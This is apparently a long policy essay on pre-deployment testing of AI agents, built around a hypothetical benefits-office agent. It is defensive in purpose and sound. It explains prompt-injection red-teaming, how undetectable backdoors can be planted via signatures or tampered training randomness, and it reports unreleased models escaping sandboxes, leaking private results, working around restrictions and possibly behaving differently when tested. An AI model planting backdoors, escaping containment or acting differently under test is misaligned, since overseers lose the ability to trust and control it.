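The newest models resist prompt injection much better than those of 2025. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results that Anthropic published in July for a Gray Swan benchmark. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of beating Claude Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test with 129 scenarios, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 when it controlled a web browser, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

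In figures published in October, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol 99.99% robust against direct injection and 97.13% robust against injection through outside content, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The second figure means that about one attack in 35 succeeded. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 also did worse when attacks came through tools and outside content, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026). The OpenAI and Gray Swan figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the two companies' newest models.

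The choice of model matters to the benefits office, because an attacker was ten times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. Price and general ability are poor guides, since Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance, which could be due to chance. Even a 0.2% success rate per attempt is high for a system that reads thousands of documents. None of these tests included the office's upload form or case files.

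### Repair and fresh attacks

After the first round, the testers give the supplier the complete logs of the 18 successful attempts, which should show where each attack got through. For example, the PDF software may have let through a line of invisible text, or the model may have followed an instruction that a caseworker could see.

The quickest repair would be a filter that blocks the wording of these 18 attacks. All 18 would then fail when rerun, but the agent would be no safer against an attack worded differently. Rerunning old attacks proves little, mainly because the supplier knows what they are and may have fitted the repair to them without meaning to.

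An attack can also fail on a rerun by chance. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, many didn't work a second time, although at least half worked again on the more resistant models. If each of the 18 attacks works half the time, about nine would fail on a single rerun even if the supplier had changed nothing.

The testers should still rerun each old attack several times, because a success would prove that the repair had failed. They can also keep these attacks as a routine check for later versions.

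Suppose the supplier makes the more thorough repair. A model without tools now reads each document and fills in a short form, and ordinary software decides on the payment. The testers study the new design and make 3,000 new attempts, none of which succeeds. At the old rate of 3%, they would have expected about 90 successes. The true rate may still be above zero, but it has evidently fallen.

But the new attacks could also fail because they are weaker, for example if the testers are tired or their software produces 3,000 versions of one bad idea. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates before counting. The office's testers should also report how many different approaches they tried, and should include at least one person who wasn't involved in the first round. They can run a sample of the new attacks against the unrepaired agent. If these succeed about as often as the first 600 did,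 the new attacks are probably no weaker than the old ones.

The office also has to check that the agent still does its job, because an agent that refuses every claim would pass the security test. To do this, the office runs a batch of honest applications, including some with creased scans and unusual doctors' letters, and counts how many claims the repaired agent wrongly refuses and how many more it passes to caseworkers than before. If the supplier then loosens the new checks because caseworkers complain about the extra work, the results of the 3,000 attempts no longer apply to the agent the office is about to use, and the testers have to attack the changed version.

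### The release decision

The outside testers write the report and can estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. The head of the benefits office, or another official responsible for its losses, decides whether the town should accept that risk to public money and applicants' addresses, because that is not a technical question.

The signed decision should include the threat model, the success criteria and the results of both rounds, along with the version numbers and known gaps from the test's evidence record. An official who sees only "3,000 attempts, no successes" might not realise that an earlier version made payments in response to planted instructions, or that the result depends on a repair only a few weeks old.

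The official can approve the agent, refuse it, or approve it with restrictions, such as a payment limit of 50 euros for the first three months. An approval should also state what would end it. A new model version, a higher payment limit or an additional tool would each create an untested system, and the supplier may install new model versions automatically unless the contract forbids it.

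## What a passed test shows

The official who decides whether to deploy the benefits agent now has a report that 3,000 attempted attacks on the repaired version all failed. This is harder to interpret than a successful attack, which anyone can check by running it, as *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out about an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The official has no similar way to check that the repaired version is secure, and the result may only mean that the testers never thought of the attack that works.

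### What 3,000 clean attempts rule out

Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n. A long clean run is very unlikely if p is large, so it is evidence against large values of p. Statisticians usually reject any value under which the result had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The largest value that remains satisfies:

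(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 attempts all fail, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper limit of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, on the true success rate. If the true rate were 0.2%, the testers would have had only a 0.25% chance of seeing no successes. If it were 0.05%, they would have had a 22% chance, so the test can't exclude that rate.

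The 95% means that an agent with a rate above 0.1% would pass such a test without a failure less than 5% of the time. That does not make it 95% probable that the rate is below 0.1%. The 0.1% is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate may well be zero.

Only attempts made since the last repair count towards n. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm the new fault could do. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. The 600 attempts from the first round therefore can't be added to the 3,000.

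Each attempt also counts only as evidence about the goal the tester was pursuing. If testers tried to obtain the invented address in 500 of the 3,000 attempts, the limit for address leaks is 3/500, or 0.6%, six times the 0.1% limit for all 3,000.

A rate of 0.1% sounds low, but a fraud ring can try often. With a hundred borrowed identities and ten uploads under each, it has 1,000 tries. At that rate, its chance of at least one success is:

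1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63

The table gives the same calculation for other test sizes, always using the highest rate that the clean result leaves open.

| Clean attempts | Upper limit on the rate | Attacker's chance with 100 tries | Attacker's chance with 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |

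The office would need about 58,000 test attempts, all unsuccessful, to limit an attacker with 1,000 tries to a 5% chance of success. As a rough guide, testers have to make far more attempts than the attacker will.

The 63% is pessimistic because it assumes the worst rate consistent with the test result. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to average over all possible rates. They show that, for an observer who starts with no opinion about the rate, the probability of a further t hours without failure after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). If we count attempts instead of hours, the probability that all 1,000 of the ring's tries fail, after 3,000 failed tries in testing, is 3,000/4,000. The ring therefore has a 25% chance of success, which is still too high for an official to call the agent secure.

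### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

Both figures depend on the assumptions that attempts are independent and that the test resembles later use. These assumptions can hold well enough for accidental failures. Testers can draw applications at random from last year's files, and next year's honest applicants will probably submit similar ones. Littlewood and Strigini mention industrial projects in which later use confirmed predictions made from such tests.

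First, the testers' attempts aren't independent, because many are variants of the same idea. Suppose the 3,000 attempts consist of 30 ideas with 100 variants each, and all variants of an idea succeed or fail together. The testers have then effectively run only 30 trials, and the upper limit is about 10% instead of 0.1%. The outcomes of real variants are partly correlated, but nobody knows how strongly, so the report can't simply correct the figure.

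In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli assume that the probability of failure per input stays constant over time, and note that the analysis becomes even harder if it doesn't. That probability rises when an attacker learns from earlier attempts. For example, an applicant whose first upload is refused can use the refusal to change the second.

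The assumption about later use is the more serious problem. Software's failure rate depends on the source of its inputs. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another. The 3,000 attempts against the benefits agent came from a few testers over a few weeks. A fraudster with an idea that none of them had might succeed on the first try, while an unskilled applicant might fail 10,000 times.

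Engineers can often deal with such uncertainty by testing a product under harsher conditions than it will meet in use. A bridge that holds twice the permitted load will also hold the permitted load. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this seldom works for software because software fails on particular combinations of events, not when some measurable stress gets too high. An agent that resists a long, cunning instruction may still follow a cruder one.

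The 0.1% therefore applies to attackers who work like these testers, not to attackers in general. It is still worth knowing, particularly if the testers were good.

### Failure rates too low to test

Even without an attacker, testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago, because civil aircraft are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years.

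Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

Repairing faults as testing finds them doesn't shorten the time required enough. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much running time had raised the estimate less than fourfold, because the faults that often cause failures show up early and the remaining ones rarely cause any. In some large systems, about a third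 of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether other evidence could close the gap:

- A supplier's record helps less than one might expect. If all ten of its earlier agents proved secure, an observer with no prior opinion should expect the next one to be secure with a probability of 11/12. The formula is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and it assumes that the new agent is similar to the old ones, which is hard to establish for software.
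- Two programs by different teams can check each other, but they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If the office had two language models read every payslip and each misread one in 1,000, it couldn't conclude that both would be wrong only once in a million.
- A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

Combining different kinds of evidence helps only modestly. A thousand hours of failure-free testing can support a typical time to failure of a million hours only for someone who already believed that figure before the test. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method then available could validate such requirements for complex software.

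Butler and Finelli found one exception, and it applies to the benefits office. A flight controller processes at least ten inputs a second, so testers can hardly run it faster than real time. A system that receives one input a day and needs a tenth of a second to process it could meet the same requirement after 1.3 years of testing. The benefits office also receives applications slowly, and attack software can submit thousands overnight. The office could probably run 58,000 attempts if ordinary software can judge most of the results. But the extra attempts would lower the limit only for attackers who resemble the testers.

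The repaired design offers a better way to gain confidence, because a small conventional program now decides on payments from a short form. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, although they knew of no examples in 1993. Comparing an income with a threshold comes close to being such a problem. The supplier could prove, for example, that the program never approves a payment unless the tax authority has confirmed the income. Somebody still has to check that this is the right thing to prove. *some notes about anthropics new results* similarly warns that the value of machine-checked proofs in cryptography depends heavily on how people word the theorem.

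### A backdoor that testing cannot find

In the cases so far, more or better testing might have found the weakness. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest supplier can remove that possibility. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few insignificant details of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

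The first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature with a public key, and nobody without the secret key can forge one. The supplier adds a signature check to the model. For each application, the check treats some of the details as a message and others as a possible signature. Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature, so the model behaves normally. When the supplier writes a valid signature into the insignificant digits of an application, the check changes the model's answer.

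Goldwasser and colleagues proved that without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This holds for any classifier, even if the searcher can read the altered model's code. For the benefits office, three billion clean attempts would therefore be no better than 3,000. The upper limit from the rule of three would be correct for everyone without the key, but the supplier's employee, who has it, would succeed every time.

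An auditor who reads the code might still notice the signature check. The second construction hides the backdoor from auditors too, but only in certain simple models. The supplier follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers used to start training. No efficient test can distinguish the finished model from one trained honestly, even given all of the model's internal numbers and the training data. However, anyone who sees one manipulated application alongside the original can work out the key and reuse it.

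Goldwasser and colleagues proved this stronger result for networks with a single hidden layer. They call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the long training that larger networks usually receive. So the theorem doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor in a modern language model from an auditor with full access.

#### Whether the assumptions still hold

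Like most proofs in cryptography, these depend on unproven assumptions that certain problems are hard. The signature construction assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The construction with tampered random numbers assumes that it is hard to find short distances in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A variant for another type of simple network assumes that sparse PCA, a statistical problem, is hard.

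AI systems have attacked much of cryptography in 2026, but neither of the two main assumptions has been disproved. One-way functions could not exist if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. Knodel (2026) notes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that this question is still open. Individual signature schemes can fail without affecting the theorem. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, but a dishonest supplier could use a different scheme. The same applies to the weaknesses in deployed cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December without naming the algorithms.

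The lattice assumption came closer to failing on 30 November, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems much faster than expected. The algorithm works on structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient. The backdoor proof doesn't need that structure, because it relies on arbitrary lattices. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, a review group of cryptographers reported that Anthropic had found no new attack on unstructured lattices. Three companion papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the four people who proved the backdoor theorem, told NPR for *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack matters only in a world with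 quantum computers at least as large as the Earth. In the same report, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less relaxed and spoke of "enormous volatility for cryptography".

#### Who could plant one

The supplier has more power here than an outsider who can only poison training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, such as the decisions recorded with past applications. The attack works only if the model learns from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same thing, so a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this.

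The result offers testers limited reassurance, because the defender needs examples of the trigger and the office has none before rollout. Kaneko also points out that reconstructing a trigger is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists. After a fraud, the office could use the forged applications to work out what the other triggers look like. If a supplier writes the backdoor directly into the model, the office may not be able to do even that.

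Goldwasser and colleagues discuss remedies that don't require finding the backdoor. A supplier could prove cryptographically that it trained the model as agreed, as long as the proof also covers the random numbers used in training. This is expensive and suits a customer who already knows exactly how to train the model, which the benefits office doesn't. Randomized smoothing adds noise that can mask a small trigger, but a supplier who knows the noise level can choose a larger one. The office's best protection is still the separate check on income, because it works whether the model misreads a payslip by accident or by design.

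Even a system without a backdoor may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. If it does, a passed test is weak evidence of how it will behave after rollout.

### The weakest necessary evidence

The official therefore has several kinds of evidence of very different quality, and has to reach one decision. An average would be misleading, because 3,000 clean attempts can't make up for a missing check on the supplier. The rule that Singh and colleagues applied to tests of agents on copied websites is stricter. For a conclusion D, list every kind of evidence without which the argument for D would collapse, and grade each as absent, weak, moderate or strong. The support for D is then the lowest grade on the list:

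L(D) = min e(d), for all d in Rel(D)

Rel(D) is the list of necessary kinds of evidence, and e(d) is the grade of each. Evidence of unknown quality counts as absent.

One of Singh and colleagues' worked cases concerns software that detects attacks on a water plant. Researchers test it on SWaT, a physical testbed with real controllers and instruments. Singh and colleagues grade the records of each run, the containment of the attacks and the realism of the network as strong. The test still gives only weak support for concluding that the detector will protect a particular city's water plant, which has a different layout and whose attackers may have other ways in. The evidence that the test attacks resemble the likely ones is weak, and so is the evidence that results carry over from one plant to another. Repeating the same attacks would not strengthen either. The researchers can gather the missing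 evidence or limit their conclusion to how the detector performed on this testbed against these attacks.

A safeguard can shorten the list. If a check against the tax authority's records catches every false income, the office no longer needs strong evidence that the model reads payslips correctly, at least for payments that depend on income. Instead, it needs strong evidence that the check works. Singh and colleagues add that the safeguard must not depend on the component it guards. If the office looks up the tax record with a number that the model read from the payslip, a manipulated model could supply the number of someone with a lower income, and the check would confirm the false figure. The office should take the number from its own verified file.

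The rule is useful mainly because it directs effort to the weakest point. It gives no probability that the agent is safe, and Singh and colleagues say that even strong grades on every item would not prove it safe. The result also depends on who writes the list. Singh and colleagues forbid removing an item just because its grade is inconvenient, but a supplier who wants the contract can always argue that some item wasn't necessary. The outside testers should therefore write the list, preferably before anyone knows the grades.

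### A definition of "tested"

Calling a system "tested" is incomplete without saying which attackers it was tested against, which version was tested and for what use. A first definition could be that a system counts as tested, for a given threat model, version and use, if people with the knowledge and access described in the threat model have attacked that version, configured for that use, and recorded the results. Whether the system passed depends on the success criteria that the office set beforehand.

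The repaired version of the benefits agent would count as tested against applicants and fraud rings who upload documents, for payments of up to 200 euros. It would count as tested against the supplier's own staff only if the testers had also tried attacks that staff could carry out. Reports of failures need the same details as reports of passes. "HAWK failed" is incomplete because the attack that took only a few hours was against a weaker version of the scheme.

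The chatbot that NVISO described failed against a simple variation on the attacks its developers had tried. By this definition, it was still tested if their threat model included only people who copy published attacks word for word, which leaves "tested" meaning very little. The definition therefore also needs to require that the threat model include the attackers a competent person would expect in that use. Anyone can reword a sentence, so the chatbot had not been tested for public use.

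OpenAI's sandbox is a harder case. The company had tested it but assumed that the package service would only deliver packages. A competent person might have assumed the same at first. But after its staff saw an agent reach the internet in late May, a reasonable threat model had to include agents using shared services to communicate and escape, which the earlier test did not cover. A system can therefore stop counting as tested when people learn of a new kind of attack, even if its code has not changed.

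## What counts as rollout

A duty to test before rollout needs a deadline, but an organisation can start using an agent gradually. The most workable deadline is the point at which the system can affect people or computers outside the test. This applies even if the organisation calls it a pilot, a preview or research access, or hasn't announced anything.

The table lists degrees of exposure in order of reach. The last row covers a model's weights, the internal numbers needed to run a copy of it.

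| Degree | Who is exposed | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed test | Nobody outside, if the isolation holds | Yes, by deleting the environment |
| Parallel running: the system processes real cases, but nobody uses the results | People whose data it reads | Yes, except for leaks |
| Internal use by the organisation's own staff | Staff, and anyone the system can reach through their accounts | Staff can stop, but earlier actions remain |
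| Selected partners | The partners and their customers | Mostly, if the provider runs the system and can cut off access |
| A small share of users | That share, and people their cases concern | Mostly, if the old procedure still works |
| Everyone | All users, and people their cases concern | With difficulty, once people depend on it |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone a downloader chooses to target | No, because copies remain |

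Wider reach does not always mean more harm. An internal agent with an administrator's password can do more damage than a chatbot with a million users. A test also belongs in the first row only if it is actually sealed. AISI's exercises with open internet access exposed strangers to risk, so they count as rollout, and a sealed test should have come first.

Parallel running is harder to classify. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its handbook for running large services, describes a version called teeing, in which a new system receives a copy of live traffic and its responses are discarded. OpenAI similarly takes old conversations and has a new model answer in place of its predecessor. This revealed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to work around restrictions, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

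Rollout has begun once caseworkers see the benefits agent's results, as in the trial period that Puntschuh and Fetic describe, because a caseworker who has read "possible forgery" beside an application will struggle to ignore it. If the results go only to a log, the agent has no effect on decisions, but it still receives real applicants' documents, and one of them may be malicious. The office therefore has to finish the security test before the parallel run starts, and can use that run to measure reliability.

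### Models that nobody has released

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued against relying on tests before public release. According to METR, such tests suit cars and toys, whose main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company, and a test just before release comes too late to prevent that. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may secretly misuse the model, or the model may pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself outside the company.

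Internal use can last for months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months, and that Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement in April 2026. Staff may also use versions without the usual safety filters. In November METR reported that unreleased models were behind much of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Unreleased models have already affected people outside the companies. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed in July that an unreleased model had hacked its way onto the internet and published benchmark results it had been told to keep private. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s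 escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares such cases to an aircraft that crashes on bystanders during a test flight.

Under a rule tied to public release, a company could legally use an untested model internally for months. But METR's argument does not defeat a duty to test before *use*. If internal use counts as rollout, the company has to test the model before giving it to staff. METR wants tests for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and calls testing before release probably necessary, though insufficient. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that the word "deploy" can often be read to include internal use.

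Theft doesn't fit this reply, because a trained model can be stolen whether or not anyone uses it. METR points out that a company can end the risks of using a model by no longer using it, but the stored weights remain worth stealing. The release date makes little difference to the risk of theft, however. Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier for outsiders to steal than a public one. The remedy is a separate duty to secure the weights, which has to begin before training. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic delayed training a recent model for this reason.

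An early test may also miss worrying behaviour. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to assess Mythos Preview's alignment before letting staff use it as an agent. About a dozen parallel checks found no coherent misaligned goals, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use, according to *Alignment Assessment (Part 1)*, a summary of the company's report. Internal use therefore needs its own limits and monitoring, as the first stage of rollout.

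One advantage of public release as a trigger is that everyone can see it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that policymakers and the public lack the information to judge internal use, so a duty at that stage would be hard to enforce without mandatory reporting. A sensible rule would require a first test before internal use and a fuller one before release.

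### Release in stages

In a staged release, each expansion depends on the results so far. The plan needs conditions for entering each stage, a limit on how many people or how much money the system can affect, criteria for stopping, and a way to roll back. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA with the FBI and an Australian partner, recommends starting with the maker's own staff, then a few customers, then gradually more, and having an emergency stop.

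Engineers call the small early group a canary, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail (0.05 × 0.20). That overall figure may look like ordinary noise, so engineers have to compare the canary with the rest of the service over the same period. Comparing this week with last week is riskier because users may have behaved differently. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

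Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 small claims a month. After the official has approved the repaired agent, the schedule could look like this:

| Stage | Reach | Most it can pay out per month | Condition for entering | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running, 1 month | All claims, results hidden | Nothing | Installed software matches the tested version | The agent tries to contact anyone |
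| Recommendations, 1 month | 50 claims, a caseworker decides each | Nothing without a caseworker | Staff have explained every disagreement with the agent | A summary misleads a caseworker |
| Small payments, 3 months | 50 claims a month, up to 50 euros | 2,500 euros | A practice rollback has worked | An address leaks, or two wrong payments occur in a week |
| Wider use, 3 months | 250 claims a month, up to 200 euros | 50,000 euros | New attacks on the current version have failed | As above, or three claims name one bank account |
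| Full use | All claims, up to 200 euros | 200,000 euros | Another round of attacks has failed | As above |

The stages provide different amounts of evidence. If the agent makes no serious errors on 1,000 claims in the parallel run, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.3% on its serious error rate for similar claims. With no serious errors on the 150 claims in the small-payments stage, the bound would be 2%. That stage is still useful because it is the first to involve real payments without a caseworker's approval.

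A stage without incidents provides little evidence about attackers. If the office assigns claims to the agent at random, about five of a fraud ring's hundred identities will reach the agent in the third stage, and the ring can collect at most 250 euros, so a patient ring would wait for full use. The schedule therefore has testers try new attacks before the larger increases. The office should also assign people rather than claims, or a refused applicant could keep reapplying until the agent gets the case.

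To roll back the agent, the office needs enough caseworkers to take over. It could also hold each payment for a day, so that stopping the agent cancels any payments still on hold. Any caseworker should be able to stop the agent, but only the head of the office should be able to restart it.

### Knight Capital and the eighth server

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars from 45 minutes of faulty trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

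Knight had written new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was opening that day. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers, and it reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the code over several days from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the switch started Power Peg on the eighth.

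Power Peg was supposed to stop when it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, and had not retested Power Peg afterwards. The server therefore kept sending orders, and turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

The SEC did not report which tests the new code had passed, but the code worked wherever Knight had installed it. Knight had not tested Power Peg since the change in 2005, or checked that all eight servers held the new version. More tests of the new code would not have helped, but the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. The benefits office's comparison of hashes at rollout would serve the same purpose if it covers every machine.

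Knight had installed the code in stages, but this gave little protection. The exchange's programme opened only on 1 August, so the earlier days presumably produced no relevant orders, and Knight did not make each stage depend on the results of the last. The SEC (2013) noted, when it announced a 12-million-dollar penalty, that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened and that nobody had acted on them. Knight also had no procedure for halting the system. During the crisis, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which started Power Peg there too. Because returning to an old version can also be unsafe, the office should rehearse its rollback before it needs it.

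### CrowdStrike and the update that was not code

The security company CrowdStrike sells the Falcon sensor, a program that monitors customers' computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, by Microsoft's count, and disrupted hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

CrowdStrike had two kinds of update. It released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage the release of smaller content files, which tell the sensor what to look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) emphasises that these files are configuration data, not code.

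The faulty file belonged to a type with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the company's tests missed the mismatch. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the last field, which accepts any value, so the sensor did not need to read the missing one. The file type also passed a stress test in March, and four sets of detection rules of this type worked in customers' systems that spring. The July update was the first to require a particular value in field 21. When the sensor tried to read that value, it accessed memory it should not have and crashed Windows.

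CrowdStrike had tested the sensor, the file type and earlier content, but had not run the new file in a sensor before sending it to customers. It relied on the March test, the earlier successes and an automatic checker built on the false assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. Even a small canary release would very probably have revealed the fault, because the file crashed computers almost at once.

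CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair computers that had already crashed. It took until 29 July to bring about 99% of the Windows sensors back online. CrowdStrike now tests each new content file, releases it in stages, and lets customers decide when to install it. The official guidance on safe deployment, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) linked to the outage, covers configuration changes as well as code.

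### When a tested system becomes untested

Rule 4 also requires testing during implementation. A tested system can count as untested again if its threat model, version or use changes. But the benefits office can't hire outside testers to attack the system every time the supplier corrects a spelling mistake. Some laws require a new assessment only after a substantial change.

To decide whether a change matters, the office should go through the evidence behind its release decision and ask which results the change could alter. CrowdStrike's distinction between code and data is a poor way to decide this. A new language model invalidates all the results of attacks on the old one. New PDF software invalidates the tests with hidden text, but not a proof about the program that approves payments. Correcting a telephone number on the upload page affects none of the evidence.

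People can misjudge whether an old test result still applies after a change, as Knight did in 2005 when it moved a piece of code and broke an unused function. The supplier should therefore have to show why the old result still applies, and if it cannot, the office should retest. Deleting unused functions leaves less to retest.

Better attacks can also make a test result obsolete, as the security engineer Ross Anderson illustrates in the textbook chapter *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020). In 2000 a laboratory might have certified a lock that resisted picking for ten minutes, without considering bumping, another way to open locks. By 2010 better tools had made bumping a major threat. Some insurance laboratories, including some in Germany, have withdrawn certificates as attacks improved, but American ones seem reluctant to do so.

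According to Anderson, makers of cars and medical devices used to test them exhaustively before sale and then rely on that testing, because a repair meant a physical recall. Phones and laptops were online and got security patches about once a month. Cars and medical devices are now online too, so they also need patches. In Anderson's view, assurance increasingly depends on how long and how diligently the seller will maintain the product. A contract for the benefits agent should therefore guarantee security updates for as long as the office uses it, and advance notice of every change.

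A duty to test first can conflict with the need to patch quickly. The known weakness stays open during a retest, and CISA warns that attackers can study a published patch to learn what it repairs. A hospital may have to install an urgent patch on its infusion pumps after only a brief test, because patients need the pumps running. The benefits office can switch the agent off for a few days while it retests and let caseworkers decide the claims.

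## Laws that already require testing before release

Rule 4 does not specify what triggers the duty to test, what to test for, where to test, who judges the result, or what happens if the system fails. Lawmakers and officials elsewhere have had to answer at least some of these questions.

| Rules | Trigger | What to test | Where | Who judges | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on trading algorithms | Deployment or substantial update | Unintended behaviour, effects on the market | Separate from live trading | A person chosen by the firm's senior management | No authorisation to deploy |
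| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Sale or first use | Performance and compliance, including resistance to attack | Mostly the supplier's choice | Usually the supplier | No sale; fines |
| EU AI Act, largest models | Mainly the computation used in training | Large-scale risks, by adversarial testing | Not specified | The developer, supervised by the European Commission | Restrictions, recall, fines |
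| China's standard for generative AI | Public launch of a service that can influence opinion | Training data, answers, refusals | Not specified | The provider or a hired assessor, then the regulator | No registration, so no launch |
| US rules for federal agencies | Use of "high-impact" AI | Expected results and risks in real use | Not specified | The agency | The agency stops using it, unless it grants a waiver |

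Only the trading rules insist on a separate test environment, and only the Chinese standard has numerical pass marks.

### Trading algorithms

The closest match to rule 4 is a law on software that buys and sells securities. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm to define its test methods before it deploys a trading algorithm or substantially updates one. The methods must ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, follows the rules of each exchange, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must be able to switch the algorithm off where necessary. The firm also tests the connection to each exchange to check that the algorithm handles orders and incoming data correctly.

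Someone designated by senior management then authorises deployment. Before deployment, the firm must set limits on how many securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and how many exchanges it uses. If software had enforced such limits, they might have stopped Knight Capital's eighth server long before it reached 4 million trades.

Article 7 describes the protected environment more precisely than rule 4. It requires tests for unintended behaviour and market disorder to be kept separate from the "production environment", which includes the hardware, order routing, market data, databases and risk controls used in live trading. The same requirement would rule out a test copy of the benefits agent that has a live connection to the payment system.

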